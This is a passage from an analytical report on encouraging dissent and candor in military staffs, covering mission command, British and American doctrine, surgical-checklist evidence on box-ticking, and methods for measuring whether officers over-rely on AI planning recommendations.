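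It is even less clear how long any improvement lasts. Frazier and colleagues cite a study in which people's ratings of how safe they felt, taken six weeks apart, had a correlation of 0.27. A survey in March may therefore be a poor guide to how people feel in May, and a new commander can change the climate again. Training juniors as well as leaders, as airlines do, at least avoids relying on one good commander.

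### Does safety have to come first?

People sometimes speak up without feeling safe, so psychological safety is not strictly a necessary precondition for voice, though *Exploring the Influence of Ethical Leadership on Voice Behavior* calls it one. Allan McDonald refused to sign the Challenger launch recommendation despite heavy pressure, and the Israeli noncommissioned officer kept sending warnings after her superiors had dismissed them. If safety and voice both follow bell curves, the correlation of 0.31 between them means that about 40 percent of the people who feel less safe than the median still speak up more than the median.

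A weaker version of the claim is more plausible: a procedure will mostly fail where people are afraid, because they will use it to say something harmless. Several federal agencies already ban retaliation against employees who use their formal channels, but POGO found that employees still feared it.

The opposing view is that a required procedure can make objecting safer by making it routine. Suppose a commander thinks one officer in ten is disloyal. Disloyal officers object to half of her plans, and loyal ones to 5 percent. When an officer volunteers an objection, the chance he is disloyal rises from 10 percent to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or 53 percent. If every officer has to name a weakness in every plan, she learns nothing about his loyalty from the objection, so it is much safer to make. But she also can't tell how worried he is unless he adds how serious he thinks the weakness is.

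This view has some support. The directors at Johns Hopkins said the formal program gave them "cover and support" for dealing with difficult physicians. Huang, Wilkinson and Barry (2023), in *The role of contextual voice efficacy on employee voice and silence*, argue that institutions such as unions can protect people who speak up, so safety needn't depend only on the immediate boss. Edmondson also expected safety to grow when people take a risk and the team doesn't punish them.

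In Sherf and colleagues' six-month survey, people who spoke up more in one month did not feel safer later, which suggests that speaking up does not build safety by itself. But the survey covered ordinary speaking up, and a required round in which the commander responds well could have a different effect. The response probably matters more than the speaking, because if an officer names a weakness and the colonel sighs, everyone in the room learns to be careful.

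On this evidence, a headquarters shouldn't wait for a good survey score before adopting any procedure. It can start with procedures that take little courage, such as written estimates before a meeting, and use them to show how the commander treats unwelcome answers. Signing a nonconcurrence that goes to division takes much more courage, and officers may not do it until they have seen smaller objections received well.

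An exercise could show whether officers speak up when they notice a mistake in an AI recommendation. The chief of staff plants one, such as a ford marked passable on the wrong date, and lets the staff discuss the recommendation. Afterward, everyone privately writes down whether they noticed the mistake. If six officers noticed and two spoke, the staff's main problem is silence. If only one noticed, making people feel safer won't help much, because the others didn't see anything to object to.

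### Safety and standards

A staff can feel safe and still plan badly. Edmondson warned that psychological safety doesn't mean permissiveness, and she expected it to improve performance only by leading people to do things such as check assumptions. It's better for officers to feel safe admitting that they didn't check the AI's fuel estimate than to hide the omission, but somebody still has to check the estimate. Frazier and colleagues also cite a study in which psychological safety made cheating more likely in teams whose members judged actions mainly by their results.

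The commander therefore has to treat the person kindly while testing the claim rigorously. Duke Health's *Psychological Safety Culture Survey Technical Report* (2025) includes a statement that describes the aim well, on whether staff settle disagreements by what is best for the patient, regardless of who is right.

High standards can make officers go quiet again, though, if they think they need proof before speaking. The commander can avoid this by hearing the objection first and asking for evidence afterward. When the engineer says she doesn't trust the riverbank, the commander can ask what would settle the question, then give her two soldiers and an hour to check.

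## Candor and disagreement in mission command

Hearing an objection before asking for evidence fits military doctrine. The American and British armies both want subordinates who think for themselves, and both make this part of an approach they call mission command.

Under mission command, the commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to choose how. The fictional brigade's lead company might get the order, "Seize the ford by 0200 so that the battalion behind you can get around the enemy at the bridge." If the captain finds the ford flooded but can cross half a mile away, he can go ahead because he knows the reason for the order. If he didn't know the reason, he would have to stop and radio for instructions, and the radio might not work.

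This requires the commander to trust the captain to choose sensibly and report honestly what he finds. The captain must also trust that the commander has given the real reason and will back him if a reasonable choice turns out badly.

Mission command comes from the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose leaders found that detailed orders from a distant headquarters were often out of date when they arrived. Germans later called it *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", and the British and American armies adopted versions of it in the late twentieth century. In 2012 the U.S. Army defined it as using mission orders to enable "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* gives a later definition, an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralizes execution appropriate to the situation".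 The phrase "appropriate to the situation" allows a commander to give subordinates very little freedom.

### Before and after the decision

British guidance is especially plain about the duty to object. In *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook for people who plan military operations, the Ministry of Defence tells them "it is your duty to invite and offer challenge", where "challenge" means much the same as dissent. It also tells them to accept it "if the eventual decision remains unchanged".

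A British Army (2023) doctrine note on followership, the skill of serving well under a leader, makes the same point. It quotes William McRaven, a retired American admiral, who wants officers to voice their concerns about an order but not to go back to the team room and roll their eyes.

Commanders have good reasons to expect support after a decision. If the brigade chooses the upstream crossing and the planners who wanted to attack the bridge keep half the artillery aimed at it, the result may be worse than either plan. A commander may also listen more patiently to an objection if she knows it will end when she decides. But everyone has to be able to tell when the decision has been made, and people in NASA's Starliner meetings often couldn't. An officer writing in the British Army's *Followership through Change* wants both a space to challenge and "a point where the decision is made".

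### Objecting, departing from an order and refusing one

In May 2017 General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, called for "disciplined disobedience to achieve a higher purpose". *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017) reports that Milley expected future units to be surrounded, constantly moving and often out of contact with their headquarters. He gave the example of a young officer ordered to seize Hill 101 to destroy the enemy. If the officer saw that the enemy was on Hill 102, Milley wanted him to take Hill 102 without calling back for permission.

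The officer in the example doesn't disagree with his commander, although it sounds like a general inviting his officers to disagree with him. Both want to destroy the enemy, and the officer has seen something that the commander hasn't. The table separates this from two acts that people often confuse with it.

| | Objecting before a decision | Departing from an order | Refusing an unlawful order |
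|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The engineer tells the commander that trucks will sink in the riverbank | The captain finds the ford flooded and crosses elsewhere | A lieutenant refuses to shoot prisoners whom the company can't spare anyone to guard |
| What justifies it | Honest doubt about the plan | Facts the commander didn't have | The law |
| If the commander hears the reason and still insists | Carry out the plan | Carry out the order | Still refuse |

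If an officer argues for attacking the bridge, loses the argument and attacks it anyway, that is not disciplined disobedience, because the commander has already considered the officer's reasons. The officer might be justified if he discovered on the way that the enemy had abandoned the bridge, because the commander would not have known that. If the radio works, he should usually still call first, because the commander may know that friendly artillery is about to hit Hill 102.

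The British Army's note puts both departing from an order and challenging an unlawful one under the heading "intelligent disobedience", which risks blurring the two. A captain who departs from his orders by crossing a river away from the ford is relying on what his commander wants, but a lieutenant's reason for refusing to shoot prisoners doesn't depend on whether his commander wants them dead. The note also groups unlawful orders with immoral and unethical ones. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, but an officer who disobeys a lawful one because he thinks it immoral may be committing an offense.

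Loyalty can keep people from speaking up about the worst acts. The British Army cites the 2003 killing of Baha Mousa, an Iraqi civilian, as an example of misplaced loyalty. Its report on unlawful killings in Iraq described a "wall of silence" among soldiers protecting one another.

The first column matters most for staff officers because they usually work close to the commander and can tell her what they know. A planner who thinks the crossing is too early and quietly changes the time in the written order is hiding a disagreement that the commander needed to hear, not showing initiative. Milley's speech therefore offers little help to the engineer who has doubts about the mud, except to confirm that she needs to know what the crossing is for.

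### Britain's guide to reasonable challenge

*The Good Operation* grew out of Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq War, which reported in July 2016. According to the ministry's summary, the inquiry found that the government was prone to groupthink, with too little challenge and diversity of thought. Civil Service World's *As the Grenfell Inquiry report shows, lessons are not easy to learn* describes how 20 officials in the ministry spent ten days reading Chilcot's report. A smaller team then worked on what to change. One result was a one-page guide to "reasonable challenge", which the handbook includes and the British Army reprinted in 2023.

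Half of the guide is for the person hearing the objection, who should consider it seriously and, when turning it down, explain why, with evidence if necessary. That person should never sideline objectors, even afterward, and shouldn't expect them to have a solution ready. The other half is for objectors, who should be polite and concise, give their logic and evidence, and speak up before it is too late to change course. The guide suggests that a private talk or a small meeting may work better than a big meeting where people are taking positions.

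Some of this advice is uncomfortably close to the unspoken rules for keeping quiet that Detert and Edmondson described, such as having solid data and not embarrassing the boss. An engineer with a bad feeling about the mud could read the guide and conclude that she should wait until she has measurements and the colonel is alone, but by then he may have decided. The advice to listeners is more useful because it asks people with power to do something they often don't.

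The government preferred this kind of advice to a new formal power. A parliamentary committee had proposed letting senior officials demand a written direction from ministers they thought were bypassing proper procedure, and make it known to Parliament. According to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot inquiry* (2018), the government replied that an additional process might create "unnecessary antagonism" between officials and the prime minister. It pointed instead to training and to a "shadow board" of junior officials who discuss the same subjects as the most senior national security officials, a response that disappointed the committee.

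Little evidence shows whether the guide changed anything. In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Your say survey 2013* (2014), which predates the inquiry's report, 33 percent of the ministry's civil servants thought it was safe to challenge the way things were done there. In September 2016, in the Civil Service's *Learning from Chilcot* (2016), the ministry's top civil servant asked several questions, including whether staff could challenge received wisdom, and said the answer was often "not really" or "not always".

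Two senior officials gave different accounts of the ministry's culture of challenge in about 2018. Roger Hutton, who had worked on the ministry's response to the inquiry, told Civil Service World that challenge had "quite a strong foothold now". Stephen Lovegrove, the ministry's permanent secretary, told Ross, in *Going in with our eyes open*, that "we don't have a particularly optimised culture for giving challenge". The ministry scored 31 percent for leadership and managing change in the 2017 staff survey, about 16 points below the average for government departments. In 2013 that group of questions included the one about whether it was safe to challenge.

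Hutton was judging his own project, and Lovegrove was explaining why people needed more training, so neither was a neutral observer. The ministry's 2018 answer to Parliament, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, listed the guide, the courses and the handbook as progress. These show that the ministry acted on the problem, but not that anyone spoke up who would otherwise have kept quiet. Civil Service World's editors noticed groupthink again in the government's response to Covid, though that involved far more than one ministry. Comparing answers to the 2013 question from before and after the guide, alongside answers from departments without one, would be more informative.

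### What candor costs an officer

American generals have been frank about the gap between doctrine and practice. In the same 2017 speech, Milley said that "what we do in practice is we micromanage". War on the Rocks reported that he also said the Army couldn't take a "magic pill" in wartime to make everyone comfortable with freedom. General Townsend said that many in the Army find mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. In the same article, senior leaders blamed mandatory training for taking away junior leaders' chances to lead. Too many requirements can also push officers into false reporting.

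Milley promised praise for officers who disobey for the right reasons. A scholar at the Army War College asked Breaking Defense what would happen if such an officer's choice led to heavy casualties or a friendly-fire incident. "We don't like failure," the scholar said, and "we tend to punish people". An officer who expects credit only if things go well has a good reason to follow the original order, because any failure would then result from someone else's decision.

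These are the impressions of well-placed people, and they mostly concern initiative in the field. They are much weaker evidence than a study following the careers of officers who objected and officers who didn't would be. Still, even a small penalty for candor could have a large effect over several promotions. Suppose that one major in five objects freely, and that doing so lowers the chance of promotion at each rank from 50 to 40 percent. After three promotions, only about 11 percent of the remaining officers would object freely. This could happen without any vindictive commanders if raters found agreeable officers slightly easier to work with. The effect could also run the other way, if commanders favor officers who have saved them from mistakes.

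The British Army's note tends to treat silence as a fault of character. It calls followers who weigh personal risk against reward "survivors" and those eager to please "yes people". But if candor does hurt officers' chances of promotion, those with ordinary ambitions will behave like survivors, and lectures on moral courage won't reduce the risk of speaking up.

Changing who writes an officer's evaluation might help protect dissent. Forces News' *Army promises 'independent audit' to drive 'cultural changes'* describes a British plan to extend 180- and 360-degree reporting, which draws on people besides an officer's superiors, to middle-ranking officers. A lieutenant colonel who mocks objections would then risk a worse evaluation. In a staff of eight, however, he could probably guess who had complained.

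### When the commander endorses an AI's plan

An AI system has no rank, but once the commander issues its plan as an order, officers have to carry it out like any other order.

Before the order is given, officers may be less sure whether they can still object. Suppose the colonel looks at the AI's ranking, says "That looks good" and leaves for another meeting. He may mean only that the plan deserves a closer look, but the engineer may think he has decided and drop her objection. The colonel can prevent this by saying, "I haven't decided, and I want objections until 1600."

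Mission command also gives the commander a reason to write the order's statement of purpose herself. A language model can easily add a plausible purpose to any task, but that purpose may not be hers. Suppose the AI ranked the upstream crossing first because it should result in fewer casualties, while the commander chose it because it offers the best chance of taking the bridge before the enemy blows it up. The captain at the flooded ford needs to know the commander's reason, because he might wait for the water to fall if the aim is to save lives but should hurry to the other crossing if it is to take the bridge intact.

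### Who is responsible, and for how long

Many officers hold that responsibility for a decision can't pass to a machine. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), instructors at the US Army's staff school, defend this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They argue that the commander must decide because the Army will hold the commander accountable, and nobody can hold a computer accountable. In their example, an AI routes a runaway trolley toward one person or five. Its designer is still responsible for the result, and whoever chose to let it decide shares that responsibility.

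*The Good Operation* makes planners personally responsible for what they contribute, so a staff officer who forwards an AI's fuel estimate has to answer for it, even if "the machine said it was okay", as a player at the Army War College put it.

By this argument, commanders should decide, but they may only have time to approve what the AI recommends. Mackiewicz (2026) writes in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that faster threat detection requires commanders to act more quickly than experience or traditional procedures allow. Ringquist and Thompson report that by late 2023, the Israeli military was treating an AI system's results in Gaza as recommendations for lethal strikes within 20 seconds or less, with a reputed error rate of 10 percent. They also caution that critics often overgeneralize about these systems and that humans still made the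 final decisions.

A 2025 goal cited for the United States is 1,000 decisions an hour to select or dismiss targets. If each decision took one person 20 seconds, six people would have to work almost without a break. At that pace, an officer can look at a screen and press a button, but has little chance to find out whether the patrol log behind the recommendation is wrong. The officer would still be responsible on paper for the judgment.

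Ringquist and Thompson also worry that officers who keep deferring to an AI may gradually lose the ability to judge, even if the AI's answers are better than theirs would have been. Drawing on Aristotle, they argue that people acquire practical judgment by exercising it. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't measure the effect. If they are right, giving an officer more time would help less over the years. They recommend teaching staff to plan both with and without AI.

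Choosing how to take a bridge is much slower than approving targets, so the brigade should have time for real judgment. Staff can still feel hurried when the AI produces options in seconds. A useful warning sign in the Ministry of Defence's handbook is that politics or military planning, rather than events, is shortening the time for a decision. The brigade has to hurry if the enemy will destroy the bridge at dawn, but the commander can wait for the engineer if the only reason to decide by 1400 is that the AI finished at 1330.

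When events really do move too fast, the commander can set limits beforehand, much as staff can file standing objections. American policy on autonomous weapons, as Ringquist and Thompson describe it, leaves people authority over the limits on a weapon's use without requiring them to control it manually. A brigade commander could similarly decide in advance that the AI may reroute supply trucks but may not send anyone across an uninspected ford. She would then be responsible for a decision she had time to think about, and the staff would have time to object to the limits before they took effect.

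## How required procedures turn into box-ticking

A commander who sets limits on an AI, collects drafts and answers objections in writing will want proof that the staff are doing their part, usually a record such as a signed form or a ticked box. Box-ticking means completing the record of a procedure without doing what the procedure was for. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have counted deaths before and after a checklist became mandatory and have also watched operations to see whether staff followed it.

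### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three points: before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Many items check simple facts, such as whether the team has the right patient and has accounted for every sponge. Others are meant to get people talking. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps, and the anesthesia and nursing staff raise any concerns. A nurse with a doubt gets a turn to mention it, much as a lieutenant does when officers speak in reverse order of rank.

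Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterward. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, staff carried out all six for about 94 percent of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, but complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. The conversation may have helped, or something unrelated may have changed. The researchers couldn't measure how often teams did the introductions and briefings, which are the parts most like a procedure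 for dissent.

Ontario then made hospitals report publicly on their use of a surgical safety checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted one. Across more than 200,000 operations, after adjusting for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The hospitals reported using the checklist nearly every time.

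Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran a fairer test of the checklist in two Norwegian hospitals, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015). They drew lots to decide the order in which five surgical specialties would start using it. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, specialties still waiting to start serve as a comparison for those that have started, which helps to separate the checklist's effect from a general improvement in care. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but that could be due to chance.

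*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticizes this trial on two grounds. First, the 11.5 percent leaves out about a quarter of operations, those in which teams didn't complete the checklist, and teams may skip it in the operations most likely to go wrong. But Haugen and colleagues also reported the result with those operations included, and complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 without them. Second, the patients differed, since orthopedic operations made up 33 percent of the total before the checklist and 55 percent after. The researchers adjusted for this and still found that the odds of a complication roughly halved. However, drawing lots can't balance the groups very well with only five specialties.

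### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the Ontario study was too small to settle whether there was a modest benefit. It was large enough to detect a fall like the one in 2009, when deaths dropped by nearly half, but its results fit anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. If the observed difference was real, it amounts to about 60 fewer deaths in three months, which is well worth a few minutes per operation.

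Another possible explanation is that the 2009 study overstated the checklist's effect. It compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, so other changes may account for some of the improvement. Each hospital had a local leader for the project, support from its administration and a full-time data collector, and the local leaders learned where care was weak before they introduced the checklist. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before. Haynes and colleagues reply that such a large improvement is unlikely to happen by itself in under a year, and that the results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the room. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how much the checklist contributed.

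The two studies also conflict less than their headline figures suggest. The four hospitals in rich countries are the better comparison for Ontario, and their death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, a drop that wasn't statistically significant either.

The third explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist on paper more than in practice. Evidence from Scotland gives this some indirect support. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, describes a study of every acute hospital there, in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6 percent relative fall in deaths. Deaths fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist, and patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar trend. But the checklist was part of a national safety program, so other parts of the program may also have contributed.

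All three explanations are probably partly right. Based on the evidence, I think the list helps modestly in well-run hospitals if teams actually go through it.

### What observers saw in the operating room

Staff often record a required procedure as complete without carrying it all out. At one children's hospital, the records showed that teams had completed the part of the surgical checklist due before the first cut in every operation. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) compared those records with what observers saw in 142 operations. On average, teams carried out 4 of the 13 items, and none carried out all 13. Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist rather than the staff's character.

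Other researchers have also found that surgical teams record using the checklist far more often than observers see them use it. Observers of 854 operations at ten hospitals found that most teams stopped to confirm the procedure to some degree, though this varied widely, but teams at all ten hospitals did poorly on discussing expected blood loss and the anesthesiologist's concerns. If that pattern carries over to a headquarters, staff will fill in the AI system's name and version but leave out their concerns about its plan.

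Procedures for dissent are probably easier to fake than most of the surgical checklist, because they consist mostly of items that nobody can verify afterward. Someone can catch a nurse's wrong sponge count by counting the sponges again, but if a team ticks "concerns discussed" after three seconds of silence, nobody can prove later that anyone had a concern.

Staff don't inevitably fake a required procedure. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, including Levy, 2014) describes work on the problem at a children's hospital. According to the patient-safety organization ECRI (2014), adherence rose from 30 to 96 percent of operations over two years. Staff helped adapt the checklist to their own work, and the hospital standardized how to run it. Managers had expected surgeons to lead the checklist but had never specified the surgeon's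 role. A headquarters makes the same mistake if it orders that "the staff will challenge AI recommendations" without specifying who speaks, when, and who has to answer.

### Army officers with too much to certify

Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College described the military version of the problem in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015). Wong had earlier reported that company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days. Unless some requirements overlapped, even a company that wasted no time could complete only 86 percent of them. Yet the officers Wong and Gerras interviewed said that units routinely reported meeting the requirements.

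Many officers first insisted that they didn't lie, then described signing for training that hadn't happened, usually in softer terms such as "checking the box". Wong and Gerras call this ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. Superiors often suspected that the reports were false and accepted them anyway.

The officers interviewed were not a random sample, so this evidence can't show how common false reports were. But they had little reason to invent stories that made them look bad, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on their honesty. Their priorities were often sensible. A captain who skips an online course to take soldiers to the rifle range may be making the right choice. The harm comes from certifying the course as completed anyway, because headquarters then never learns that the captain had to choose between the two.

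### From too little time to false records

Suppose the division above the fictional brigade has an embarrassing exercise in which everyone accepts a bad AI plan. The division then requires every plan to come with separate human drafts, labels on AI content, a red-team paper, written answers to objections, and a signature from each of eight sections. Doing all this properly would take nine hours, and the brigade can spare six.

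1. The brigade does three of the five properly and has no time for the red-team paper or careful answers to objections.
2. Division can easily see whether the documents arrived on time. To see whether anyone thought about them, it would have to send someone to watch.
3. The chief of staff reports honestly that there is no red-team paper and gets an angry phone call. A neighboring brigade, just as short of time, sends two paragraphs from a chatbot and gets no call.
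4. The next month, the brigade sends two paragraphs as well. The officers think of this as keeping division happy, not as lying.
5. A new captain finds the two paragraphs in the files and assumes that this is what a red-team paper looks like.
6. Division sees that every brigade is complying, concludes that the requirements fit the time available, and adds a sixth.

Nobody in this story set out to deceive anyone, and by the fifth step the captain doesn't know anything is missing. The last step makes the problem worse because false reports remove the evidence that there are too many requirements.

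Harsher penalties for faking may not help much. Suppose a chief of staff is penalized ten times as severely for a fake paper, if division discovers it, as for a missing one, and division discovers one fake in 50. The average penalty for faking is then a fifth of the penalty for submitting nothing. Division would have to catch more than one fake in ten to make faking the worse choice, and it can't do that by reading the papers more closely if a good fake looks like a real one. Language models have made good fakes very easy to produce. The same pressure leads staffs to offer throwaway options, attach labels that nobody reads and keep a resident skeptic whose objections they acknowledge but ignore.

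An easier change is to make honest reporting safer. Division could let a brigade write "not done, no time" without penalty, as long as it says which requirement it dropped and why. Some staffs would abuse this, so someone should ask why a brigade drops the same requirement every month, but the reason may be that the requirement isn't worth the time. Division could also time how long a real staff takes to do a new requirement properly before adding it, and agree to remove an existing requirement whenever it adds one.

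### What counts as relying too much on an AI

A headquarters that can't trust its forms needs another way to tell whether a dissent procedure still works. Counting how often officers disagree with the AI is easy but isn't enough, because disagreement is useful only when the recommendation is flawed.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a set of definitions that makes this precise. They apply when a person makes a judgment, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision.

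| First judgment | AI's advice | What the person does | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first judgment | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first judgment | Incorrect self-reliance |

Two ratios follow from these. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share in which they switch when they were wrong and the AI was right. Ideally both would be 100 percent. When the first judgment and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or already had the same opinion.

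Researchers don't all use these definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used an older definition, which counts any wrong decision after wrong advice as over-reliance. It would count an engineer as over-reliant even if she had misjudged the ford before seeing the AI's answer. The newer definitions avoid this, but they require a record of the person's first judgment, which is another reason for officers to write theirs down.

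### One hundred decisions

Suppose two staffs, North and South, each choose between two plans 100 times, and the AI recommends the wrong plan to each staff 20 times. Before seeing its advice, the officers on each staff pick the right plan 70 percent of the time, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. They therefore start out right in 14 and wrong in six of the 20 decisions where the AI is wrong, and right in 56 and wrong in 24 of the 80 where it is right.

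Each staff initially disagrees with the AI in 38 decisions. Only the officers are right in 14 of these, and only the AI is right in the other 24. The staffs then respond differently to the AI's advice.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Correct self-reliance | 12 | 4 |
| Over-reliance | 2 | 10 |
| Correct AI reliance | 20 | 12 |
| Incorrect self-reliance | 4 | 12 |
| Final decisions that differ from the AI's | 16 | 16 |
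| Final decisions that are right | 88 | 72 |

Both staffs end up disagreeing with the AI 16 times and switching to its answer 22 times, so by either count they would look equally independent to a commander. However, North's relative self-reliance is 86 percent (12 out of 14), while South's is 29 percent. Relative AI reliance is 83 percent for North and 50 percent for South. North gets eight more decisions right than the AI. South gets fewer right than it would by always following the AI, and barely more than by ignoring it.

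A target for disagreement would make this worse. If an order required officers to reject the AI's advice 20 times in 100, a lazy staff could comply by rejecting 20 recommendations at random. On average, 16 of those would have been right and four wrong, so the staff's accuracy would drop from 80 percent to 68.

Even good ratios miss some failures. In six of the 100 decisions, the officers and the AI independently made the same mistake, so neither staff had a disagreement to resolve. The ratios also need more data than a staff usually has. North's 86 percent comes from only 14 decisions, and a staff with a true rate of 60 percent would get at least 12 out of 14 about one time in 25.

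Most importantly, these measures require someone to know which answers were right. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mainly used them for tasks with a known answer, and 20 of their 22 experiments tested people without special expertise. A headquarters can seldom score its choice of plan, but it can score smaller judgments whose outcomes soon become known, such as whether a ford would be passable on Thursday or how much fuel a battalion would use.

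The AI's errors may also follow a pattern that makes them harder to judge. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, 46 people used an AI to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. People were worse at telling when to rely on a version of the AI trained on data with too many dengue cases. The participants were online volunteers, not doctors, but a planning tool that nearly always favors the indirect route could cause similar trouble.

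### Planting errors

A chief of staff can create cases with known answers by planting errors in AI recommendations during exercises. An earlier example used one planted error to find out whether officers had missed it or had noticed it and kept quiet. A series of planted errors can also show whether speaking up changes anything.

Suppose someone outside the staff plants 20 errors in AI recommendations over a year of exercises. At least one officer notices 14 of them, someone tells the meeting about 10, and the plan changes in three cases. The largest loss comes after officers have spoken, when seven reported errors lead to no change. More training in spotting AI errors would do little for this staff, because the commander hears the warnings but doesn't act on most of them.

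Such a drill is informative only if the staff can find the error with the documents and time they have. Some errors should be subtle, like the wrong sensor for the weather in the Air Force trial, because a staff that catches misspelled place names may still miss subtler ones. The errors should also be fairly rare, because officers who expect one in every briefing will check more carefully than they normally do.

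The person running the drill should include untouched recommendations and count false alarms, as in tests of an AI critic. A few successes also prove little, because a staff that catches only 55 percent of errors will catch five out of five about one time in 20.

Drills can also lead an officer to mistake a real error for another test. The staff should therefore treat every reported error as real until someone checks it. Nobody should plant errors in a plan for an actual operation, because the staff might miss one and carry out the flawed plan.

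### Comparing drafts and tracing objections

Other evidence comes from ordinary work, such as the drafts that officers file before and after they see the AI's plan. People rarely accept or reject a language model's answer whole. An officer might take the AI's argument about surprise but not its recommended route. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest comparing such drafts to measure how much of the text changed and how similar the sentences and paragraphs are in meaning. They also suggest tracking whether people check the sources. They don't report testing these methods on a staff.

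Counting changed words could badly mislead a planning staff. An AI polishing the prose may change 60 percent of the words without changing the plan, while an officer who replaces "upstream" with "at the bridge" changes the plan in a few words. A reviewer should instead compare a short list of choices, such as the route, start time, main effort and biggest risk. If officers switch to the AI's choices in nearly every case and their written reasons only repeat its text, they are probably deferring to it. If they switch just as often but cite a patrol report they had missed, the AI may be helping them as intended.

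Reviewers need to trace objections in both directions. Working forward, a reviewer picks ten objections at random and finds out whether anyone checked each one, whether the commander answered it, and whether any promised change reached the order that the companies received. A commander can accept an objection in the meeting, and the change can still be lost because someone forgets to update the map.

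The reviewer works backward from ten changes to plans, asking what prompted each one. This catches objections that never went on a form, such as one the engineer raised quietly in the corridor. The reviewer can also start from things that went wrong in the exercise and ask, in confidence, whether anyone had expected them.

Watching meetings is still necessary. Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter, describes a tool called CheckPOINT that observers use to score how well a surgical team delivers the checklist, as well as which boxes it ticks. An observer in a headquarters could note whether the commander asked a follow-up question, or whether the request for objections lasted only a few seconds. People behave better when someone is watching, so the observer will probably see the staff at its best, and poor performance even then means the problem is serious.

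### How staffs can game the measures

Each measure can become another box to tick, especially once officers know that their superiors are comparing scores.

| Measure | How a staff can game it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance ratios | File careless first answers, so that switching to the AI looks like good judgment | Score the first answers as well |
| Planted errors | Warn one another that a drill is on, or report errors everywhere | Let outsiders choose the dates and count false alarms |
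| Drafts before and after | Get the AI's plan early and file an altered copy as the first draft | Ask the author to explain the draft without notes |
| Traced objections | Raise trivial objections and accept them, such as moving the start by five minutes | Have an outsider rate how much each change mattered |

These countermeasures take time, which the staff already lacked. Division should probably use one or two measures on a small random sample instead of requiring all four from every brigade. It should also keep the results out of officers' evaluations. A chief of staff has much more reason to find out the date of a drill beforehand if a poor result will mean losing a promotion than if it will only bring help with the problem.

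Division could also test a procedure before making it permanent. Following the Norwegian trial, five brigades could adopt the procedure one at a time, in an order drawn by lot. Outsiders would plant ten errors in each brigade's exercises before it adopts the procedure and ten after. This would usually detect a rise in the share of errors caught from 40 to 70 percent, but not from 40 to 50. It would detect less if the brigades differed a lot. If the share doesn't rise and the procedure takes three hours per plan, division can drop it.
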